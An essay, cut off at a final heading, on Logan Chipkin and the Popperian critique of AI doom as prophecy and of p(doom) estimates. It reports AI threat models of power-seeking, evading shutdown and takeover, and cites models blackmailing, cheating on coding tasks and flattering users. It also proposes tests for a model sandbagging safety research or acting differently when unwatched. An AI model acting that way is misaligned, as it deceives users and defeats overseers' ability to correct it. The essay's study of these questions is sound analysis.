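# Logan Chipkin's Popperian critique of AI doom as prophecy

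## Who Logan Chipkin is and the ideas the critique starts from

AI doom is the prospect that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Some researchers and writers confidently forecast it, and many assign it a probability. The Popperian critique of these forecasts draws on Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher of science, and David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. Its central claim is that the future of AI depends on knowledge nobody has created yet, so a confident forecast of catastrophe is prophecy, a claim to know what nobody can yet know. Logan Chipkin, a writer in Philadelphia, has spent several years promoting the philosophy behind this critique.

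### Chipkin's work and circle

Chipkin holds a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in biology, according to *Logan Chipkin*, his author page at Quillette, an online magazine that has run five of his pieces. He interviewed the Oxford physicist Chiara Marletto about constructor theory in *Constructing the Universe*, for the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British organizer of philosophy debates. Constructor theory is an attempt by Deutsch and Marletto to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. On a personal page, Chipkin says his day job is writing educational material for a Bitcoin startup and developing better ways to fund science.

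Chipkin's podcast, *Fallible Animals*, opened with an introduction to Popper's philosophy and later featured interviews with Deutsch, Marletto and other physicists. He also contributed to *The Sovereign Child*, a book credited to Aaron Stupple "with" Chipkin that applies the same philosophy to parenting. It had sold 18,000 copies by January 2025, according to Chipkin's newsletter.

Stupple and Chipkin also co-founded the Conjecture Institute, a nonprofit with Chipkin as president and Deutsch among its advisors. It publishes books, offers online courses, produces films and a podcast, and supports physics research. Its founders think the theory of knowledge is relevant to every human activity, and that a wrong theory of knowledge leads people to pursue approaches that fail in fields including the creation of artificial intelligence.

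Rat Fest, a philosophy weekend that Chipkin hosts in Philadelphia, predates the Institute. About 25 people came to the first and 45 to the second, and in *Rat Fest 2024* Chipkin expected 60 at the third. "Rat" is short for "rationalist", a word that two different groups use. Critical rationalists follow Popper. The other group, known simply as rationalists, is the community around the website LessWrong, where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has been the main influence and most people think about uncertain questions in probabilities. In *Philly Rat Fest*, his LessWrong advertisement for the 2023 meeting, Chipkin welcomed "Rats of all stripes" and noted that rationalists and Bayesians had come the year before. But the core of the audience is Popperian. The science journalist John Horgan attended in September 2025, and in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025) he describes people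 who share an enthusiasm for Popper and Deutsch.

Little of what Chipkin has published or said in public concerns AI. In the eleventh episode of *Fallible Animals*, made in late 2019 or later, he and Carlos De la Guardia, an amateur researcher on artificial general intelligence (AGI), discussed how to act when life is unpredictable. In *Rat Fest 2024*, Chipkin (2023) announced a September 2024 workshop by De la Guardia on what makes human minds uniquely powerful. In a fundraising letter for 2026, Chipkin and two colleagues at the Conjecture Institute listed creativity in AGI among the Institute's themes and promised a collection of essays on AGI.

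The fuller argument against AI doom therefore has to come from the writers Chipkin follows and works with, the most important of whom is Deutsch. Another is Brett Hall, the Conjecture Institute's "ambassador", who spoke on AI at Rat Fest in 2025. In *AI and Philosophy of Science*, Hall (2025) complains that people who fear AI and people who want to accelerate it both wrongly assume that it will create knowledge by some version of Bayesian reasoning, which revises numerical degrees of belief as evidence arrives. In an August 2026 article about De la Guardia's research, the Institute took the related position that more computing power and better language models will not lead to AGI. Deutsch reserves the term "AGI" for a program that can create new explanations as people do, while most others use it for AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

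### How knowledge grows, according to Popper and Deutsch

Critical rationalism is Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then eliminate errors from their guesses through criticism and testing. Evidence never proves a theory, and Popper held that it doesn't make a theory more probable either. A failed prediction shows that the theory, or something assumed along with it, is false, but a successful prediction doesn't show that the theory is true, because false theories also have many true consequences. Because of this asymmetry, Popper defined a theory as scientific if some possible observation would contradict it.

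In an early episode of *Fallible Animals*, Chipkin illustrates the process with the solar system. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published his guess that the planets travel around the Sun on paths built from circles. Johannes Kepler later tried to fit a circular orbit to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. His best attempt was off by eight arcminutes, roughly a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that, so Kepler concluded that the circle was wrong and guessed instead that Mars moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity later explained why planets follow such paths. It also corrected Kepler by showing that planets pull on one another and so disturb each other's elliptical orbits.

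A failed test does not show where the error lies. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, guessed that an unseen planet was responsible, and in 1846 found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, but it did not exist. This time the error was in Newton's theory, which Albert Einstein's general relativity replaced. So the judgment that a theory has failed is also a guess, open to criticism like any other.

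Philosophers have long objected that this leaves people without a reason to act on science. They argue that if two centuries of success gave Newton's theory no support, an engineer has no reason to trust it over an untested rival. Popper answered that it is rational to act on the theory that has best survived criticism, even though nothing guarantees that it will continue to survive. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, replied that a theory's record of surviving tests is no guide to the future unless one accepts the inference from past to future that Popper had ruled out. The dispute matters for AI because laws, research budgets and a decision to halt development all depend on some view of what the technology will do.

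Fallibilism, the view that any belief may be mistaken and none can be finally justified, comes from the same picture. It requires believing in objective truth, since a belief cannot be mistaken unless there is something for it to be mistaken about. In *David Deutsch*, an interview published by the investor Naval (2023), Hall says it is a common misconception that inquiry will one day end with a complete set of true theories. A fallibilist expects even the best current theories to contain errors.

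Fallibilism alone favors neither side of the AI debate, because a forecast of extinction could be wrong and so could a forecast that all will be well. A critic of doom also needs a way to tell which claims about the future deserve to be taken seriously. For this the Popperians use Deutsch's idea of a good explanation, which is one whose details are hard to change while it still explains what it is meant to explain.

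Deutsch introduced the idea because he found testability too weak a filter. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, yet no scientist should bother, because it doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares two explanations of winter. In the Greek myth, winter comes each year when Persephone has to return to the underworld and her mother, the goddess of the harvest, grieves. A storyteller could substitute other gods with other motives and account for winter just as well. The details of the modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, can't be swapped so easily, because the tilt fixes the angle at which sunlight falls at each time of year. It also implies that summer in one hemisphere is winter in the other, which the myth's tellers had no reason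 to expect.

The standard is useful but somewhat loose. Deutsch gives no measure of how hard an explanation is to vary, so two careful people can disagree about whether an argument about AI meets the standard.

In *Knowledge Creation*, Hall applies the standard to a question close to the dispute over doom. Deutsch holds, as a principle of physics, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The brain is a physical system, so a suitable program could do what a brain does. Anyone who denies this has to treat the brain as an exception, and Hall objects that such an exception is ad hoc because it sets aside a theory of great reach without offering another explanation. Nobody yet knows what the program would be, but Hall is committed to the view that an artificial person is possible, so the dispute with the forecasters of doom is not over whether machines could ever think.

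### The argument for AI doom

The most prominent statement of the opposing case is by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. What Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes down to four steps:

1. People can build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. The goals of such an AI will not reliably be the goals that people wanted it to have.
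3. The AI would gain the power to pursue its own goals.
4. People would then lose control of their future, or die.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, including planning and invention. The case for greater-than-human capability starts from the point that the human brain is not a physical limit. Computer hardware switches far faster than neurons fire, and a company can copy a trained program but not a human expert.

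Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument about goals on how engineers make modern AI. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well in training. Nobody writes the system's aims into it directly, and the engineers understand the procedure much better than they understand the result. A system that behaves well in training may therefore be pursuing aims that match its makers' wishes only under training conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but humans enjoy sweetness and sex for their own sake and have invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

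The argument that an AI's goals would lead it to seek power rests on the observation that some things are useful for almost any purpose. A system pursuing nearly any large goal will do better with more money and computers, and worse if someone switches it off. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call this the Problem of Power-Seeking. They say it holds only under certain assumptions, and they treat the reasons to think AI might seek power separately from the reasons to think it might obtain it. This distinction matters because a system could try to take control and fail.

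In the last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a superintelligence would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes. People would die as a side effect, even if it bore them no malice, much as ants die when builders dig foundations.

In their introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one can answer some questions about the future, including when superintelligence will arrive. They consider the outcome an easy call if someone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. Yudkowsky has long illustrated this kind of prediction with chess, where a novice facing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose that governments stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

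### Three claims against it

Popperians can grant that superhuman machines are possible and still object to the rest of the argument for AI doom, because each later step assumes something about what people will have learned. The argument assumes that when such a system arrives, nobody will know how to give it the intended goals or how to contain it if that fails. The critique's basic claim is that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this claim to AI forecasts and calls them prophecy. Deutsch distinguishes prophecy from prediction, which he defines as a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation.

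Another claim is that estimates of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI doom will happen, are meaningless. One argument for this is that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. An estimate needs some basis, and there seems to be none in ideas that haven't been discovered. Separately, Deutsch, whom the podcaster Joe Walker interviewed in *Against Bayesianism*, rejects the general practice of expressing beliefs as probabilities, an objection that would stand even if the growth of knowledge were easier to foresee. But a Bayesian can accept that future discoveries are unpredictable and reply that probabilities are for expressing that uncertainty.

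The remaining claim is that pessimism about AI is a mistake. It rests on what Deutsch calls the principle of optimism, which holds that a lack of knowledge causes every evil. On this view, people can overcome any evil that the laws of physics allow them to, provided they learn how.

Chipkin's work touches two of the three. The notes to an episode of *Fallible Animals* include the subject matter of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, among "inherently unpredictable phenomena", and the Conjecture Institute's fundraising letter describes all its work as "applied optimism". These two commitments are in tension when applied to AI. If nobody can predict what people will discover, nobody can predict that they will discover how to control a superintelligence before someone builds one. Under Deutsch's principle that knowledge is attainable, but the principle doesn't imply that anyone will have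 it by a particular date.

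## Why forecasts of AI catastrophe are called prophecy

### Popper's argument against historicism

The charge of prophecy comes from Popper's attack on historicism, the doctrine that history follows laws from which people can foretell its future course. His main targets were Marxists who held that capitalism was bound to give way to socialism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argues roughly as follows:

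1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that no science of history could predict the future of society the way astronomy predicts the movements of the planets. His argument starts from the premise that the growth of knowledge affects the course of history. He thought this was hard to deny, because even someone who regards ideas as by-products of material conditions has to admit that science and technology change how people live.

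Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step. Alasdair MacIntyre (1981), in *After Virtue*, illustrates it with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and so invents the wheel instead of predicting its invention. Popper argued more generally that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. It would have to do the work that produces them, which would leave nothing to predict. Adding more predictors doesn't help, because a group that shares its results is itself a predictor with the same limit, so no society can predict what it will later know.

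This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but less so about whether a discovery of a given kind will happen. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps with targets for future chips, and marked some targets as having no known manufacturing solution. Engineers later met many of those targets. A Popperian can reply that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. For example, the same roadmaps projected that processor clock speeds would keep rising steeply, but they stalled around 2005.

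Popper ruled out forecasts of history only as far as new knowledge affects the events, and he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. In a 1948 lecture, *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, he explained that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional, such as that water in a kettle will boil if someone heats it enough. Astronomers can safely make unconditional prophecies of eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is well isolated and repeats its motions. Popper thought long-range prophecy about modern society had no scientific basis because society is not like that.

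### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

Deutsch distinguished prediction from prophecy differently, by whether a good explanation supports the claim, so the same sentence can be either. Astrophysicists expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years. In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch notes that this follows from the theory of stars only if nobody interferes. Astrophysics cannot predict whether people will by then know how to alter a star and want to do so.

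In a more everyday example from *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch recalls an argument from his youth that color television was doomed. Cathode-ray tubes needed europium, a rare element, to produce red, and the known reserves were enough for only a few hundred million more sets. But miners extracted far more europium than the argument allowed for, and engineers replaced the cathode-ray tube with flat screens made largely from common materials. The arithmetic was correct, but it was a mistake to assume that the number of televisions would grow while people's ideas stayed the same.

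Deutsch also heard a 1971 lecture in which Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, predicted that population growth would bring catastrophes. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quotes Ehrlich's forecast that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and likens Yudkowsky to him.

Comparing AI doom to earlier failed prophecies is a weak argument against it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the predicted ends of civilization that have not happened, but grants that each forecast has its own reasoning and deserves separate judgment. Popperians have an extra reason to agree, because expecting the next forecast to fail because earlier ones did means inferring the future from the past, which Popper said nobody could justify. The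 record is also biased, since nobody would be left to record that a forecast of extinction had come true.

### Applying the charge to AI

Chipkin has promoted the premises of this argument more than its application to AI doom. The appeal he and two colleagues signed for the Conjecture Institute presents AGI as something to create and does not mention extinction. Hall has gone further, in a series of videos criticizing *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research, speed it up and become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, they kill nearly everyone.

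The Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls such forecasts prophecy builds on Hall's series. Its author objects that *AI 2027* extends present trends into a period whose events depend on future discoveries. These are explanations that nobody has thought of yet, and a curve fitted to past performance cannot predict them. The author also rejects the defense that the scenario may be wrong only about its dates, because this defense still assumes the same events will eventually happen.

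The objection works well against the month-by-month detail in *AI 2027*. It works less well against the scenario's central expectation, that AI will keep improving quickly, because a trend can continue without anyone knowing in advance how, as the one projected in chip roadmaps did for years. *AI 2027* also treated 2027 as a likely year, not a certain one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the dispute over whether AGI would transform society more to philosophical disagreement about how technology changes history than to disagreement about the technology itself. If Fisher and Severini are right, two people could agree on every measurement of today's systems and still disagree about *AI 2027*.

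Other critics use "prophecy" in a different sense. Warburton, in *When tech bros predict the future boo loudly*, reports the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz's view that predictions about technology are often "power plays". An executive who forecasts that a technology is inevitable can help to make it so, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Popper called a forecast's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for the reverse, that governments will act on their warning and prevent what it describes. If governments did, humanity's survival would not show that the warning had been wrong.

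### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's chess example is an old answer to the claim that unpredictable steps lead to an unpredictable result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he explains that a weaker player can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, for years the world's strongest player, because anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. But it is still easy to predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, when a local friend drives a visitor to the airport, the visitor can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up.

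A novice can correctly expect to lose to a chess engine even if the engine's winning idea is new to every human. This defeats the broadest form of the prophecy charge, the claim that nothing is predictable if it depends on knowledge that hasn't been created yet.

By Deutsch's standard, though, the forecast about the chess game is a prediction, because a good explanation supports it. The novice knows the engine's goal, the rules, and that neither player can change them. A Popperian can reply that none of this is known in the case of AI doom. The AI's aims are disputed, nobody has a list of the legal moves, and people are not stuck at the novice's level, because they can learn during the game, build other machines to help them, or decline to play.

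Skill also isn't enough without resources. A chess engine with only a king left cannot win, however well it plays. For the analogy to apply to AI, Yudkowsky needs to explain how a system that starts out on its owner's computers, under its owner's control, would acquire enough resources.

Yudkowsky can answer that the absence of rules favors the more capable side, which will find more of the options that nobody listed, and that people do not learn fast enough to catch up during a single game. These reasonable points are claims about how quickly each side would create knowledge. They shift the argument from whether anyone can forecast an outcome to whether this forecast has a good explanation.

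### Uncertainty as an argument for safety

The blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised another difficulty in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where a technology as radical as AI will lead and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander called it a fallacy to move from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". In his example, if astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it would do, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

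The history of nuclear physics gives the point some support. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the neutron chain reaction, which both nuclear reactors and atomic bombs rely on. Rutherford's confident forecast depended on knowledge that did not exist yet, as a confident forecast of AI catastrophe would.

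Popper's argument also applies to whatever an advanced AI might discover. If nobody can predict new knowledge, nobody can list in advance the ways it might find around its safeguards. In the LessWrong discussion under *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, one commenter concludes that unknowns could make it reasonable to put the risk of extinction anywhere from 10% to 90%, but no lower or higher. Popperians consider putting numbers on such uncertainty a separate mistake. Another commenter objects to the post's confidence in safety and would object equally to Yudkowsky's public near-certainty of doom.

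A consistent Popperian applies the same objection to predictions that AI will be safe. Deutsch rejects the assumption that bad outcomes will not happen as firmly as he rejects prophecies that they will. On this view, the right response to ignorance is to look for specific problems, criticize proposed solutions, and stay able to correct mistakes. The effects of a ban on AI are also unpredictable, since nobody can know which discoveries, including discoveries about safety, it would prevent.

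The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes the prophecy charge less carefully, because two of its own forecasts are prophecies by its standard. It predicts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment, and that AGI will not take people by surprise because it first requires a philosophical breakthrough. But if breakthroughs are unpredictable, that one could come next month.

### Warnings with an "if"

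In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They don't predict when this will happen.

The claim "You cannot build superintelligence by present methods and survive" has a form that Popper allowed for predictions. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he describes two things an expert might tell people about a typhoon. One is that it is coming, which is a prophecy they can do nothing about except take shelter. The other is that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand the storm, which Popper calls a technological prediction. He adds that a scientific law can take the form of a statement about what people cannot do, such as "You cannot carry water in a sieve." He thought social science could find such laws too, for instance that no country can introduce tariffs on farm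 goods and at the same time lower the cost of living.

Popperians have two answers. One is that adding an "if" does not supply an explanation. Well-tested physics explains why a kettle boils, but no tested theory yet connects present training methods to the death of everyone. The other is that the condition leaves out what people will learn before it is met. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence today, so whoever builds one will have learned a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares allow knowledge of how to make AI powerful to grow while knowledge of how to control it stays near its present level. That resembles the europium argument, in which one quantity grew while the relevant ideas stayed the same.

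The second answer works better against someone who claims to know that the condition will hold than against the conditional itself. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that they are describing a danger so that people will wait for the missing knowledge, much as an engineer might say that a bridge will fall unless someone finds a stronger steel. Expecting AGI at a later date does not remove the problem either. In The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights*, a blogger who has given up on AI doom lists the objection that he is "still a doomer" with "longer timelines". Anyone who thinks that AGI will eventually be possible has to say what people will need to know before they build it.

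### Can anyone test the argument for doom?

Whether a good explanation supports the conditional depends partly on whether it has been put to tests it could have failed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that it has not. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by noting that their critics expect this work to destroy the world. They ask that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives also make predictions about current systems. They do not ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They say a theory that applies only to future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

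Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems, including cases of models blackmailing people in staged scenarios, cheating on coding tasks, flattering users excessively and feeding users' delusions. They say they would expect this behavior if training gives AI alien drives that only partly overlap with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the cases fit human drives better than alien ones. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behavior because companies train chatbots to seem friendly, which they compare to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

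The criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behavior is strong. If friendly and hostile conduct both fit a theory, neither tests it. But the "human drives" theory has a similar weakness. People have done almost everything, so it is hard to think of chatbot misconduct that the theory would rule out. Both theories are easy to vary in Deutsch's sense.

Commenters on the essay defended the argument for doom in other ways. One wrote that some dangerous behavior will not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument about the future is legitimate without present examples. The same commenter complained that when researchers do produce examples, skeptics dismiss them as artificial. Another thought the argument about alien motives was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Yudkowsky has answered that endpoints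 can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. That is true of an ice cube in hot water, but that forecast rests on a theory of heat that people have tested in many other cases.

Popper allowed scientists to keep a theory after an awkward result if they could test the assumption that rescued it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers were entitled to suppose that an unseen planet was responsible, because they could look for the planet. The suggestion that a well-behaved AI is hiding other aims is legitimate on the same terms. Researchers can test it by comparing how a model behaves when the stated purpose of a task changes, or when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, and by examining its internal workings.

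Parts of the argument for AI catastrophe can be tested now. Every new model tests the claim that AI capabilities will keep growing. Experiments on current models can contradict the claim that training fails to produce the intended goals. Staged scenarios can show whether a model seeks power or resists shutdown, but not whether it would succeed in the real world.

The last part, that everyone would die, cannot be tested directly in a way that leaves anyone to learn from the result. Popper liked to say that people can let their theories die in their place. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this will work for superintelligence. They divide its history into a "before", when engineers can try ideas safely, and an "after", when the ideas have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut off but cannot take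 over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice problems and fix them. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, when OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions as the company found and corrected faults.

Researchers could get evidence on this disagreement by giving a model two matched sets of coding tasks, one described as safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. If the model did worse on the safety set without disclosing it, task difficulty could not explain the gap. The result would count against the claim that training reliably produces the intended behavior, and against relying on ordinary use to reveal problems.

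We would learn much less about extinction from such a result. People also quietly do poor work when they disapprove of the task, so the result would not be evidence that the model has alien drives rather than human ones. It also would not show a model trying to gain power. And the researchers would have found the problem while they could still act on it, which is what Barnett and colleagues expect.

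It would matter, though, for the Popperian reply that knowledge of how to control AI will grow along with AI itself. If laboratories relied on such a model for research, people's knowledge of how to control AI could grow more slowly than the knowledge that makes control necessary.

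## Why Popperians reject p(doom) estimates

### How a Bayesian arrives at a number

If a model quietly did worse on safety research than on matched tasks, a Bayesian would revise p(doom) by a definite amount. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis that AI doom will happen and E is the new evidence. P(H) is the prior, which is someone's credence in H before seeing E. P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of E. Suppose someone starts at 10%, and thinks E had a 60% chance of turning up if doom is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. P(E) is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.33, and the new p(doom) is 0.06 / 0.33, or about 18%. Someone who started at 1% and agreed about everything else would end at about 2%.

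Bayes' rule doesn't supply the prior. People often estimate one for p(doom) by splitting the argument for doom into premises, assigning each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report with six premises. The first was that building power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070, and the last was that losing control to it would be an existential catastrophe. His credences ranged from 40% to 95%, and their product was about 5%.

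An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of several premises depends heavily on those probabilities. Six premises at 0.8 each give about 0.26, while six at 0.5 give about 0.016, so two people who differ moderately on every premise reach estimates nearly seventeen times apart. Long chains of premises also tend to give low estimates, because few people are willing to assign 99% to any step and because a single chain leaves out other ways the same outcome could happen.

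One blogger's estimates show how much the inputs can change. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) set out every assumption so that readers could challenge it. Within two weeks the estimate was 3.38%. It reached 8% when Robins revised some factors during an argument with the podcaster Liron Shapira, who published the exchange as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. About a year later, Robins published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

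A Bayesian can say that Robins was learning, which is the purpose of updating. But Carlsmith points out that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way their own credences will move. Anyone who expects the next model to alarm them should already be more alarmed. By that standard, either the year brought surprises or the first estimate was too low, and in both cases the decimal places were meaningless.

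### Deutsch's denial that theories have probabilities

In the 2024 debate *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, Shapira defended the Bayesian side against Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, the Popperian hosts of the podcast *Increments*. Masrani has a doctorate in machine learning, and Chugg was working on one in statistics. When asked for a p(doom), Chugg declined because any number would be a hunch that varied from day to day. Masrani refused on principle to put numbers on beliefs.

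Popperians draw part of their case from Deutsch, who holds that a theory is true or false and has no probability. In a 2014 essay, Deutsch considered the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun, which explains a great deal. If a theory's value were a probability and this one had 0.9, its negation would have 0.1, even though the negation explains nothing. Deutsch also noted that general relativity and quantum theory contradict each other, so the claim that both are true has probability zero, although together they contain much of what physicists understand.

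Chugg made a similar point about satellites. Engineers design them using general relativity, which they know to be wrong in some way, rather than an average of rival theories weighted by credence. Shapira replied that an engineer needs confidence only in the relevant predictions, and can be more than 99% sure where a satellite will go without deciding which theory of physics is ultimately true.

Shapira's reply limits how far Deutsch's argument counts against p(doom). "AI will kill everyone by 2100" forecasts an event, and its negation is just as clear and just as useful to know. Deutsch's argument applies to the forecast only indirectly. If the forecast gets its credibility from an explanation, and nobody can measure how good an explanation is, then nobody can derive a probability from the explanation.

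### Popper on content and probability

Popper judged theories partly by their content, the set of statements that follow from them. "It is Monday and it is raining" has more content than "It is Monday", but it can't be more probable, because every rainy Monday is a Monday. In general, P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). "It will rain or it won't" has a probability of 1 but no content. Masrani remarked that anyone who wanted only high probability could fill textbooks with such tautologies. Popper concluded that scientists, who want theories with a lot of content, are looking for improbable ones.

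This is a good objection to the idea that science aims at probable theories, but Bayesians don't have to hold that idea. They want the right credence, high or low, for whatever claim matters to them. They also accept the inequality, so they too count it against detailed stories of doom. The inequality is also hard to reconcile with Deutsch's position, since bolder theories can't be less probable if theories have no probabilities.

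Shapira used a coin example to test the Popperian preference for claims with more content. In the example, a drunk friend flips an ordinary quarter ten times, gets a mixed sequence with seven heads, and announces that this coin always produces exactly that sequence. His claim fits the flips perfectly and has much more content than "the coin is fair". Masrani first suggested flipping the coin again. When Shapira ruled that out, both Popperians rejected the claim because nothing they knew about coins or thumbs could make it true.

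Shapira gave the coin a 97% chance of being fair. Under Bayes' rule, the flips don't change that figure, because a fair coin and a trick coin were equally likely to produce the sequence. A fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it, and the 3% chance of a trick coin is split evenly among the 1,024 sequences that such a coin might repeat. Chugg answered that Shapira had given reasons and then a number, whereas a Popperian just gives the reasons.

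Here the arithmetic shows why a perfect fit is no evidence for the friend's claim. It works because the possible sequences of ten flips can be counted, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI development could go.

### An event without a record

AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no frequency to compare a p(doom) estimate with. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with a figure that the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records in 1662. He found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, which anyone with the same records could check.

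Masrani and Chugg object most to comparing the two kinds of number. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in a million from asteroids and comets. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, while the figure for AI is Ord's judgment. A reader who compares the two figures might conclude that AI is 100,000 times as dangerous. Masrani thinks the two kinds of number should have different names.

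*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* reaches a similar conclusion from a position that is "not anti-Bayesian". An ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power could calculate exactly what its priors imply, but it would still lack the data to distinguish between the competing hypotheses. Even with a perfect atom-by-atom simulation of the future, people would still have to decide whether the result counted as "doom".

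This is the most damaging of the Popperian objections, and people who aren't Popperians can accept it too. It means that a p(doom) has much less authority than a death rate, though it still has meaning as an expression of how strongly someone believes something. Masrani accepts this, and is happy for people to rate their beliefs on a ten-point scale as long as they don't call the rating a probability.

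Chipkin's own argument is about pessimism, not probability. *The Rational Case for Optimism*, by Khemani and Chipkin, defines pessimism as the belief that some problems are permanent and unsolvable. Someone can hold or reject that belief without giving any odds.

### Betting on single events

Bayesians reply that people have to make decisions about events that happen only once. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Shapira offered Masrani and Chugg $1,000 against their $10 on whichever candidate they preferred. Chugg was willing to take the bet, and agreed that he would refuse it if the $1,000 were reduced far enough. If only money matters, the original bet is worth taking only for someone who gives the candidate at least about a 1% chance of winning. Chugg's choices therefore implied a judgment about the candidate's chances, even though he had named no number.

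Masrani answered that an expected value calculation multiplies the probability of each outcome by its worth and adds up the results. Without data, he argued, people invent both inputs, so they might as well start from the decision. Yudkowsky had rejected the charge that people invent such inputs years earlier in *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, arguing that the lack of an authoritative prior leaves people with a new guessing problem, not a free choice.

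Bayesians also appeal to Cox's theorem, which shows that any consistent way of grading plausibility with single numbers must follow the rules of probability. Masrani responds that the theorem applies only to people who agree to use single numbers. That is correct, and the betting example supports it. Someone might accept a bet at long odds, refuse it at short odds, and refuse both sides in between. These choices reveal a range of probabilities, and for AI doom the range could be very wide.

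Doom is also hard to bet on, because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened. Shapira suggested a workaround in which a skeptic pays him $1,000 now and he returns about double, with interest, in 20 years if people are still around. Such a bet would show that two people disagree, as Shapira and the economist Robin Hanson do. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira's p(doom) is about 50% and Hanson's is below 1%. But the bet would provide no evidence about which of them was right for 20 years.

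### Scoring the forecasters

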